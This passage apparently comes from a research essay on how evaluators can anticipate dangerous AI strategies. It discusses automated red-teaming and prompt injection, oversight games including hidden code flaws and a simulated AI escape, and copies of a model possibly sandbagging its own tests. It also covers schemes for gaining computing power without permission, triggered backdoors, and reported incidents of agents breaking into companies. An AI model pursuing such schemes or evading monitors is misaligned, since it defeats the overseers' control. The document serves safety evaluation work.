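*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger tester that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. The tester, GPT-Red, learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming challenge, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more successful attacks than human testers had. Against GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, fewer than 4% of its attacks worked.

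That could mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection very well, or only that it resists GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train it. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the time on attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, which suggests that the 4% understates its general failure rate. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

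These percentages can't simply be ranked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate doesn't estimate anything in particular unless the threat model is defined. Yin and colleagues' 45.0% counts a case as a success if any of ten tries worked, while the 4% is an average over single attempts. Vulnerability also doesn't always fall steadily as models improve. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compared Qwen models of different sizes and found that the risk of a successful injection was linked to a model's usefulness but did not consistently rise or fall.

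### Catching a stronger player

A weaker AI system could also try to catch a stronger one in the act. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work in four games:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer.
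- Backdoor Code: an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, while a third model narrates the story and decides how it ends.

They gave each model one rating as an overseer (G) and another as the overseer's opponent (H), on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

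They then related these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A model with a general lead of 400 points should win about ten out of eleven comparisons.

To bridge a gap of that size, a developer could use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so five links that each hold 90% of the time give 0.9⁵, or 59%. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of links for each game and the chance that the whole chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

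| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, so even the best of these figures is hardly better than guessing. The trends are less discouraging, because in every game except Backdoor Code, models improved faster as overseers than as opponents as their general ability rose. In Backdoor Code they improved faster as opponents, but this was because stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked at all, not because they hid flaws better. That advantage should shrink once every model can write a working flaw.

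The players were instructed to deceive or escape, and a model that describes an escape convincingly may be unable to carry it out. The games also made the overseer's job easier because she always knew what she was looking for. An evaluator who has not thought of the strategy would presumably do worse.

### How weak programs beat a superhuman Go player

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the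 capture.

The program that beat KataGo was bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records. But another researcher, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the program's games and learned to exploit the same weakness in KataGo without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically unbeatable.

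Several conditions made this possible. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, so their program could estimate KataGo's reply before choosing its own move. According to PC Gamer, the program played more than a million games against versions of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats. It started against early, weak versions and faced stronger ones as it improved. Pelrine needed much less. Once he understood the weakness, he could also use it against other Go programs.

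The Go program also had a clear result to learn from, since every game ended in a win or a loss. So did GPT-Red and the attacker from Yin and colleagues, because software or a judge model could check whether the target had carried out a specified instruction. An evaluator can't train a tester this way to provoke a strategy that nobody has defined, because she would first need a judge that recognises the strategy when it appears.

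KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training it on positions that showed the trap. This stopped the original attack, but Wang and colleagues trained their program further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: the developer's training positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, won 81% of its games against the defender produced by the nine rounds, at a moderate search setting. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original trap, which people find easy to avoid once someone points it out.

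#### A blunder or a strategy?

The Go results show that a weak tester can find a strong system's blunders, but not that it can find the system's best moves. Pelrine could make KataGo lose a ring of stones, yet he could not have predicted the moves it would use to beat him in an ordinary game. The strategies that evaluators fear most are like those moves, because they come from the system's strength.

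Even so, the results are useful to evaluators for two reasons. First, the automated search found a weakness that people had missed. They had played with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Second, some dangerous conduct by AI agents is more like a blunder than a brilliant plan. When Mythos 5 broke into a real company, it had wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated. A tester could search for other situations that cause this mistake without being nearly as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

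### Is checking easier than inventing?

A weaker evaluator may not need to invent anything if she can judge what others invent. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* made this argument in response to Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check the most powerful plans.

For example, most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 are right by multiplying them.

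Checking has the same advantage with strategies the evaluators haven't thought of, such as asking the supplier for two smaller invoices. This is a good reason to have models write long lists of possible strategies for people to read.

An unrecognisable strategy is harder for her to check than a factor. To check a factor, she needs to show that one thing is true, but to approve the six small payments, she would have to show that *no* fault in the bank's software turns them into something else. She might not manage this even if she had all the code. In Backdoor Code, the inspectors could read the whole program, yet only three of them spotted one of the flaws that GPT-4o had hidden.

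She could instead try the payments and see what happens. Thompson could confirm that his circuit worked even though he could not fully explain it. But simulated software would not contain the unknown fault, and a trial on the real bank is acceptable only if she can undo the result.

The DeepMind respondents also disagreed about judging a plan by its consequences. One strongly agreed with Yudkowsky that people can't do this from an AI's outputs, particularly when the consequences are hard to observe or to trace to their cause. Another thought people might be able to judge the reasoning behind the plan. If the model wrote in its notes that the six payments were meant to set off a fault, the evaluator would stop them even if she could not confirm the fault existed. This works only if the model records its reasoning honestly and completely. It would not help with a strategy that a blind search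 found, like Thompson's circuit, because there would be no reasoning to read.

A second AI system that knew about the fault could point out the danger, which is the idea behind using debate for oversight. On one set of questions in Engels and colleagues' experiments, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set, performance in either role changed little with capability. The researchers warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, leaving the fault unreported.

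### Copies of the target as testers

A copy of the target has the same knowledge and imagination as the target. Under the same conditions, a strategy that never occurs to the copy will probably not occur to the target either, so a copy is the best available source of ideas about what the target might do.

Conditions in real use often differ, though, and the target has many more chances to generate a dangerous strategy. Suppose it generates one particular strategy once in every 10,000 tasks. If the developer asks for ideas in 1,000 separate runs of a copy, the chance that the strategy comes up is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. In a million real tasks, it would come up about 100 times. The target may also obtain information during real tasks that the copy never had, such as a colleague's password.

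Copies also share the target's blind spots. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is why it never discovered its weakness, since an opponent that played the same way was unlikely to set the trap. A copy would be a poor judge for the same reason. Shortly before the end of one of those games, a second KataGo would also have predicted a win for the first. If a model wrongly treats an automated reply as permission, a copy that judges its logs may miss the error.

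A copy may also leave scenarios out on purpose. If the target aims to keep a certain option open, a copy with the same aim would not volunteer a test of it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) provides some relevant but ambiguous evidence. It divides automated red-teaming into explaining why an attack failed and proposing the next one. The target was better than other models at explaining failures, because it still had the context in which it had resisted the attack, but it was worse at proposing attacks. It often refused, and when it didn't, its proposals were weaker.

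The researchers call the weaker proposals "consistent with sandbagging", but they did not measure intent. A model trained to avoid writing attacks could also propose weaker tests, even if it was not trying to protect itself. Developers could try to tell these explanations apart by planting a known flaw in a model and asking it for test scenarios twice, once for itself and once for what it believes is an unrelated model with the same flaw. If it left out scenarios that would expose the flaw, but only in the tests for itself, a general reluctance to write attacks would not explain the difference.

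In the experiments, the best arrangement was to have the target explain each failure and a separate model design the next attack. An older model could design the attacks. People have had longer to examine it, and it is less likely to share an aim that first appeared in the new model, although it will also lack the new model's ideas. It need not come from the same developer, since in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, matching the tester to the target's model family was not the main reason for success. Training the tester against a variety of models seems to matter more. OpenAI's early attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against a single model, and adding more models made them look for each one's particular weaknesses.

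### Advantages that a weaker tester keeps

A tester who is less capable than the target still controls the test, which gives her several advantages:

- She can rehearse. On the challenge scenarios, GPT-5.5 was about as good as human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out first. When it could try attacks on the target and revise them, it did much better.
- She can improve while the target stays the same. Developers can freeze a model for as long as they want to test it, and meanwhile train or replace the tester.
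- She needs only one success. The target has to behave well in every run to pass.
- She can sort the results later. Panfilov and colleagues found that a weak judge hardly reduced an attacker's success if they went back and scored all 25 attempts, so a tester can produce many ideas first and find the good ones afterwards.
- She can limit what the target has to work with. If she removes the email account from the finance test, she can see whether the model's conduct depended on it.
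- She may be able to examine the target's internal workings, which the target can't do to her.

The evaluator loses most of these advantages once the model is deployed. Nobody can rewind a real payment, and a company that removed every tool the model might misuse would no longer have a useful assistant. The model can also make many attempts during deployment, and the evaluator may have to catch the first one that matters.

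## Anticipating kinds of dangerous strategy instead of particular plans

An evaluator who can't think of a stronger model's plan may still know what the plan has to achieve. In the finance test, every way of overpaying a supplier ends with money leaving the company's account. If the evaluator compares each supplier's total payments with the manager's approvals every night, she will notice an unapproved 14,000-dollar total whether the model split the invoice, asked for two smaller ones or set off a fault in the bank's software. She is then working with a threat category, a class of dangerous strategies that share an aim, an outcome or a resource they need.

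### Aims, outcomes and necessary steps

The best-known categories of aim come from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources. A system whose goal is to pay bills on time, for instance, can't do so if someone switches it off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

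An evaluator who relies on convergence doesn't need to know the model's final goal. She can offer it a chance to avoid shutdown or gain power, as Jones and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions. But honest work often requires the same means, and a model that requests access to a second ledger may need it to pay a bill. Omohundro and Bostrom also describe what would be useful for most goals, which a trained model won't necessarily pursue. If Rohin Shah is right that training mostly teaches models to finish tasks of a week or a month, many models will have little use for lasting power.

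Testers can also fail to anticipate motives. The ExploitGym agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, and few testers would have listed that as a reason to attack a company. A category defined by outcome, such as "gains access to another company's servers without permission", would have covered the attack regardless of the motive.

| What defines the category | Example in the finance test | What the evaluator can skip | Main weakness |
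|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The model tries to widen its own access | Finding out its final goal | Honest work can require the same thing |
| Outcome | A supplier gets more than 10,000 dollars without approval | Finding the route | She may see it only after the harm |
| Necessary resource or step | The model uses the connection to the bank | Working out the rest of the plan | Some plan may not need that step |

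### The attackers a nuclear plant must repel

Nuclear regulators have used categories of threat for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to stop, in its rules since 1979. It lists attributes such as the attackers' training and equipment. The version in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also names broad modes of attack, such as several groups coming through several entrances at once, but it doesn't describe a particular raid.

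The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide for governments, explains how to write a design basis threat. Officials collect intelligence on possible attackers, including their motives, numbers, weapons, knowledge of software flaws and help from insiders. They drop those who couldn't do serious harm and group the rest into types. They then adjust the result for cost and caution and fit it to the site.

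Two pieces of the IAEA's advice would carry over well to AI. Officials shouldn't discount an attacker because existing defences would stop him, since the operator might later remove a defence that the threat statement doesn't require. They should also be slow to exclude a highly capable attacker just because he seems to lack a motive. The Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office came close to this mistake when it judged a suicide hijacking unlikely.

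A design basis threat saves the regulator from having to guess specific attacks, but under the IAEA's approach each operator still has to. The operator turns the list of attributes into attack scenarios for its own site, with likely routes, the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance of detection. This division of labour is sensible because the government knows more about the attackers and the operator knows more about the building.

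An evaluator could write a similar statement for the finance assistant. It might describe an insider with a valid login to the ledger, a specialist's knowledge of payment software, and a thousand copies of itself that can communicate with one another. Including communication between copies would have helped OpenAI, whose testers assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work alone.

The hardest part would be deciding how capable to make the imagined attacker. Governments can study real groups, whereas evaluators have to infer a new model's abilities from tests that may not bring all of them out. The nuclear rules also show that a threat statement can leave out a well-known danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, Congress told the NRC in 2005 what to consider in its post-September 11 revision of the threat statement,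 which the NRC finished in 2007. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the new version covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet, as well as attackers willing to die, but not attacks from the air.

That omission is easier to defend than it sounds, because a plant's guards can't be expected to shoot down an airliner. The IAEA advises each government to set a level of threat above which the government takes over main responsibility from the operator. An AI developer that wrote a threat statement would also have to say who deals with a model that exceeds the threat described, and there may be nobody who can fill that role.

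### Starting from the loss

The software on the 1999 Mars Polar Lander had to stop the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. The software took this signal for a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, use the crash to show that a system can fail even if none of its parts does. Engineers who asked only how each part might break would not have found the problem.

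Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives.
3. List the control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each of them could come about.

For the third step, Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. They apply to the finance assistant as easily as to a spacecraft:

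| Type of unsafe command | Example in the finance test |
|---|---|
| Someone needs it for safety, but the controller doesn't give it | The model never asks for approval |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The model releases money above the limit |
| It comes too early or too late | The model asks for approval after paying |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The model keeps paying a monthly bill after the contract has ended |

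The first three steps don't require anyone to know the cause. An engineer could have written "switches off the engines in the air" without knowing about the false signal, and then required the software to check the altitude first. Similarly, the evaluator can put a check on every release of money before she knows why a model might misuse the money.

She needs her imagination again for the fourth step, and the third covers only the routes in her diagram. If the bank's software has a hidden fault that moves money without the usual command, the diagram will lack that route, and a check on the command won't stop the payment. She would still see the loss in her nightly total, which measures it directly, but only after the money had gone.

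Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. This is a good kind of test, much like planting a flaw in a model and asking an auditor to find it. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and their handbook supports these claims with workshop presentations and gives no figures. They also developed STPA for ordinary software and human operators, such as pilots, who may misunderstand a control system but don't usually search it for gaps.

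### Contracts about things nobody can describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved that under certain conditions two firms can write a good contract even when they can't describe what might happen. The firms need to foresee what they might gain or lose and how likely each result is. They can then write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

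The difficulty is getting both sides to tell the truth later, and Maskin (2002) gives a procedure for this in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. Suppose a seller agrees to develop a machine that neither side can yet describe, for a price that depends on its value to the buyer. When it is ready, both know it is worth 100 to the buyer, but no court could verify this. The buyer says it is worth 60 so that she pays less.

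The contract lets the seller challenge her. She must then pay him a fine and choose between walking away and buying the machine for 80. If the machine were worth 60 to her, she would walk away. Since it is worth 100, she buys it, which shows that she lied. If she had been honest, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have paid a penalty of twice the fine. With a large enough fine, the buyer has no reason to lie and the seller has no reason to challenge her unfairly.

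This supports the idea of defining categories by outcome, because people can sometimes make good rules about consequences without describing the causes. But the result depends on assumptions that suit two trading partners much better than an evaluator and an AI model:

| What the theorem assumes | Does it hold in AI testing? |
|---|---|
| The parties can foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities | Partly: evaluators can name many possible losses, but not how likely new ones are |
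| Both sides know afterwards what happened | Often, but not if the strategy is unrecognisable or the model has falsified its logs |
| A court can check afterwards which actions were possible | Partly: evaluators can inspect permissions, but not undiscovered flaws |
| Facts that affect nobody's payoff aren't needed to judge conduct | Usually not, because a harmless oddity can be a warning |
| Penalties deter, and the parties can't simply agree to cancel them | Doubtful: a model has no money to lose, and its developer may relax the rules |

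Maskin and Tirole use the example of a worker who makes a widget to show why the fourth assumption matters. The widget is blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't. The buyer doesn't care about the colour, but a contract that mentions it can reward effort exactly. If nobody foresaw the colours, the contract can reward only quality, which depends partly on luck. The message board in OpenAI's package service was like a red widget. It did no harm by itself, but it showed that the agents were doing something their testers hadn't planned for. An evaluator who watches only for losses would ignore such signs.

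The fifth assumption is less strict than it looks, since Maskin and Tirole show that their result often holds even if the parties are free to renegotiate, provided they dislike risk. The first assumption, that the parties can forecast their payoffs, is the most doubtful. Maskin concedes that this "may well be too much to expect" of real people, and he had in mind firms making ordinary deals.

The theorem fits liability between companies better than it fits testing. If a contract makes a developer pay for any loss its model causes, it doesn't have to list the possible causes. The developer then has a reason to look for dangers its customers haven't thought of, at least up to the amount it could afford to pay.

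### What the AI companies put on their lists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. They revise these documents often. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's main thresholds that year concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research, though it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covered similar dangers and added harmful manipulation.

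Most of these categories rely on identifying an ability that a person or a model would need to cause a disaster. To forecast the abilities of future models, the companies look for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this will sometimes work, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a complicated flaw in a program. But they see no rigorous way at present to show that a precursor is necessary, and if it isn't, a model could gain the dangerous ability without triggering the warning.

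DeepMind's framework also looks for the situational awareness and stealth a model would need to undermine human control, though the outside reviewers of its safety case doubted that severe harm requires much stealth.

A list of categories can miss some dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked list in April 2025, five months before DeepMind added manipulation, so the same persuasive model could have been flagged at one company but not at the other. A strategy can also combine abilities that are each below a threshold. The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests needed some skill at both hacking and impersonating people, and a test of either skill alone would have missed the combination.

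Severity thresholds can also leave gaps. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that slanted the advice it gave to a million finance departments might do that much damage without any single case looking serious.

OpenAI also requires a danger to be measurable before tracking it. In 2025 it put the risks of models underperforming on purpose, copying themselves and undermining safeguards on a separate list for further research. This is reasonable for a company that needs thresholds it can apply, but it means the dangers evaluators understand least will get thresholds last.

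### Computing power without permission

"Acquires computing power without permission" is a good category to try out, because more computing power would help with almost any large plan. Evaluators can test several things without knowing how a model would get it:

- They can compare use with the allowance. On the company's own machines, extra work uses processor time and electricity however the model arranged it.
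- They can leave an opening, such as a working password for a second group of servers, and see whether the model uses it.
- They can test for useful abilities, such as opening an account with a cloud provider, paying for it and installing a copy of a model there.
- They can limit what leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. If the network lets out only a gigabyte an hour, the model would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to send out a full copy of itself.
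- They can test the alarm by asking an engineer with full access to run a job that the meters miss.

The first and last of these are the most useful, because they depend least on guessing what the model will do. The network limit stops only one kind of plan, since a model can use a distant computer without copying itself there.

Suppose the model requests 1,000 hours of processor time from its manager for a job that needs 400. The manager can't judge the estimate and approves it. The model does the job and spends the other 600 hours on a project of its own. The meters show no use beyond the approved hours, and nobody has misused a password. The model has gained extra computing power, yet nothing it did clearly meets the definition.

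The evaluators could add that permission doesn't count if the model obtained it with a false statement. The model might then make only true statements but leave out the faster method. If they required it to mention every faster method it knew, it might offer the public a useful free program that also runs its calculations on users' computers, with a clause about this in the terms of service.

Arbital uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for this pattern, in which an AI barred from one plan switches to a similar one. Banning a category of plans rules out more than banning a single plan, so the AI has to search further for an alternative, but the one it picks can still fall just outside the category.

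The boundary doesn't have to be perfect. Write U(x) for how well a plan x serves the model's purpose. After evaluators block a category C, a model that simply maximises U behaves well if

U(honest work) > U(the best dangerous plan outside C).

Suppose the model values honest work at 10, stealing computing power at 15, asking for too much at 14, leaving out the faster method at 13, and recruiting the public's computers at 9. Blocking only theft makes the model ask for too much instead. Blocking the first three dangerous plans makes it choose honest work, even though it could still recruit the public's computers. A category can therefore be good enough without covering every dangerous plan, as long as the model values the missing ones less than honest work. If it values even one missing plan more, the category can fail despite covering the other 99 out of 100.

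Evaluators can't read these scores directly, and the scores may change. A more capable model might find it easier to get people to install its program, which could raise that plan's score from 9 to 11. The model would then switch to that plan even though nobody had changed the rules.

### Does every plan need the step?

Barnett and Thiergart object that a test for a necessary ability is only as reliable as the evaluators' knowledge of what is necessary. An AI system might find an "inhuman" way to do harm that doesn't need the ability the evaluators measured.

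The hardware cases support them. Specialists would have said that a circuit needed a timing part to tell two tones apart, and that a program had to write to memory to change it. Thompson's circuit and Rowhammer showed that neither was necessary.

The usual reply is that physical and economic bottlenecks are much better known than engineering habits. Computers need chips and electricity, weapons need materials, and stolen money has to go somewhere. But a page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, treats even physical confinement as an open question. It asks whether the most anyone could reasonably claim is closer to 20% or 80% confidence that a sealed-off AI is contained.

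The reply is right about the laws of physics, but the most certain bottlenecks are often the least useful. Every dangerous plan uses energy, but so does every honest one, so an alarm triggered by any energy use would go off constantly. "Every dangerous plan needs stealth" would be a far more useful rule, but CrowdStrike's faulty update gives good reason to doubt it. Evaluators need to look for steps that are both hard to avoid and rare in honest work. Sending a terabyte out of the building qualifies, but getting a manager's approval does not, because honest work needs it every day and nobody knows how many ways there are to obtain it.

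Economic bottlenecks also depend on scale. A company couldn't easily hide a data centre that used 100 megawatts, but a small model on one rented server would attract no attention. Whether the smaller system could do serious harm depends on how efficient AI software becomes, and evaluators can't judge that from electricity use.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that watching bottlenecks is still worthwhile. AISI's security team caught its agents by watching the data that left the network, although it had not predicted that they would invent fake identities. But the alert took three days, which would have been too late for an irreversible harm. OpenAI also had the right bottleneck in its package service, but its testers misjudged what could pass through it.

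A list of categories also needs an entry for everything else, and the students with the incomplete fault trees gave that entry far too little weight. Evaluators could estimate how many categories they have missed by having two teams draw up lists separately. If one team names 20 categories, the other names 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the teams have found 23 between them. A standard method for counting wild animals would put the total at 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, which leaves two missing. The method assumes that the teams think independently, but teams with the same training tend to name and overlook the same categories, so the true number missing is probably higher.

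## Inferring a general disposition from behaviour in many situations

Evaluators can study the model's general disposition rather than its possible plans. If it keeps to its limits in every situation they can stage, such as tasks involving invoices, patient records or source code, it may also do so in situations nobody imagined. Employers reason this way when they check the references of a cashier who has never worked with their safe. A test that samples many varied situations to estimate such a disposition is called a behavioural probe.

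### A glass packed in foam

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that something is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For instance, a fragile glass would break if someone struck it.

For the finance assistant, C could be any situation in which it has some way to exceed its authority, and M would be not doing so. A model's choices vary from run to run, so the evaluator also needs a probability. Her claim is that for every situation c in C,

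P(M | c) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the largest failure rate she can accept. An average can't establish this. A model that keeps to its limits 99.9% of the time may be equally reliable everywhere, or may break them every time in one situation out of a thousand.

A disposition can also stay hidden. If someone packs a fragile glass in foam and strikes it, it won't break, but most philosophers would still call it fragile and say that the foam masks the disposition. Someone who struck thousands of glasses, all packed in foam, could wrongly conclude that glass is tough. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis describes a disposition that would "straight away vanish if put to the test".

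Evaluators can easily mask a disposition by accident. If the simulated payment tool displays the 10,000-dollar limit on every screen and the real one doesn't, the model might pass every test because of the reminder. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks became much rarer when a single sentence spelled out the scope of its task.

Some philosophers say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck. Stating conditions this way would improve a safety case. An evaluator who has to write "the model respects the limit when the screen displays it" will probably notice that she hasn't tested the model when the screen doesn't display the limit.

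### Honest in one test, dishonest in the next

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. In one test, the researchers collected the children's answers, secretly copied them, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. The copies showed who had changed an answer. In other tests, children could peek when their eyes were meant to be shut, or keep a coin.

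Whether a child cheated in one test only weakly predicted whether that child cheated in another. Results on different tests correlated at about 0.23 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that honesty depends mostly on the situation and is not a single trait. Later experiments suggested that even trivial circumstances matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, although critics dispute such findings.

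Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single test is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of knowledge. He followed small groups of students for several weeks, recording such things as their moods and how often they were late. Measurements from two single days rarely correlated above 0.3, but correlations between averages over about two weeks were often 0.8 or higher.

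The Spearman–Brown formula explains the increase. If single tests correlate at r, then the averages of two sets of k tests correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this gives a correlation of 0.73, so a child's average over nine honesty tests would predict her average over nine others fairly well.

Evaluators, however, are worried about one dangerous situation, not the average of many. The correlation between an average over k tests and *one* new test is

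√k · r / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

This is 0.41 for nine tests and 0.47 for 100. It can't exceed √r, or 0.48, however many tests the evaluator adds. Averaging therefore predicts a system's usual conduct much better than its conduct on a particular occasion.

It also matters which behaviours are averaged. In 1982 Walter Mischel and Philip Peake studied 19 kinds of conscientious behaviour in 63 college students, such as attending class and handing in work on time. Averages of repeated observations of the same behaviour were fairly stable over time, with a correlation of 0.65, but different kinds of conscientious behaviour correlated at only 0.13. Similarly, running the invoice test 200 times gives a more stable measure of how a system behaves in that test, but doesn't tell you much about how it behaves in other situations.

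### When narrow training changes everything

The best evidence that AI models have general dispositions comes from an unexpected result. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should rule over people, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The original model had apparently learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

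This suggests that one underlying cause can affect conduct in many situations, which the inference from probes requires. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the questions the researchers had selected but 6% on a broader set of 48. It also lists seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, that did not show the effect.

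Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how far changes in one trait spread to others, using 24 traits. They used instructions, examples or further training to strengthen one trait at a time in three models, then measured the rest. The other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Across all the runs, traits within each of three groups tended to change together, and these groups accounted for about half the variation. One group combined narcissism, appetite for risk and power-seeking.

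The direction of the change was often surprising. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim that it was sentient made it more protective of its own existence. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of these side effects had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. Part of the change had little to do with the trait being trained, because almost any further training moved one of the models back towards its state before safety training. Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and relied on one AI judge, but their advice to repeat safety tests after any further training seems sensible.

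Betley and colleagues also showed that a broad disposition can stay hidden. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model was then misaligned only when that trigger was present. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have questioned the model on any subject and found nothing wrong, because none of her questions would have included the trigger.

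### Does misconduct in one test predict it in another?

The most encouraging result comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, protecting private data and accepting correction. Scores on different behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average, and a single factor explained 60% of the variation. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict how it does on untested behaviours.

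Other studies found much less agreement. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models on 33 alignment tests from different sources and found an average correlation of 0.107, although some groups of tests agreed more closely. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which Zaman and colleagues measured how often six models manipulated others in six environments. The models' rankings in different environments correlated at only 0.055, and the researchers concluded that models have no stable propensity to manipulate.

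The formula for a single new test shows how much these differences matter. It assumes that all tests correlate equally, including the new one.

| Study | Average correlation between tests | Most that any number of such tests could correlate with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Hartshorne and May | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* | 0.107 | 0.33 |
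| Zaman and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.23 |

Petrova and Burden's figure may be too high. One model judged every scenario, so biases in its scoring could have made the scores more alike. More capable models also tended to do better, and the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may also train models against the same list of bad behaviours, which would make the scores rise together without any common cause inside the model.

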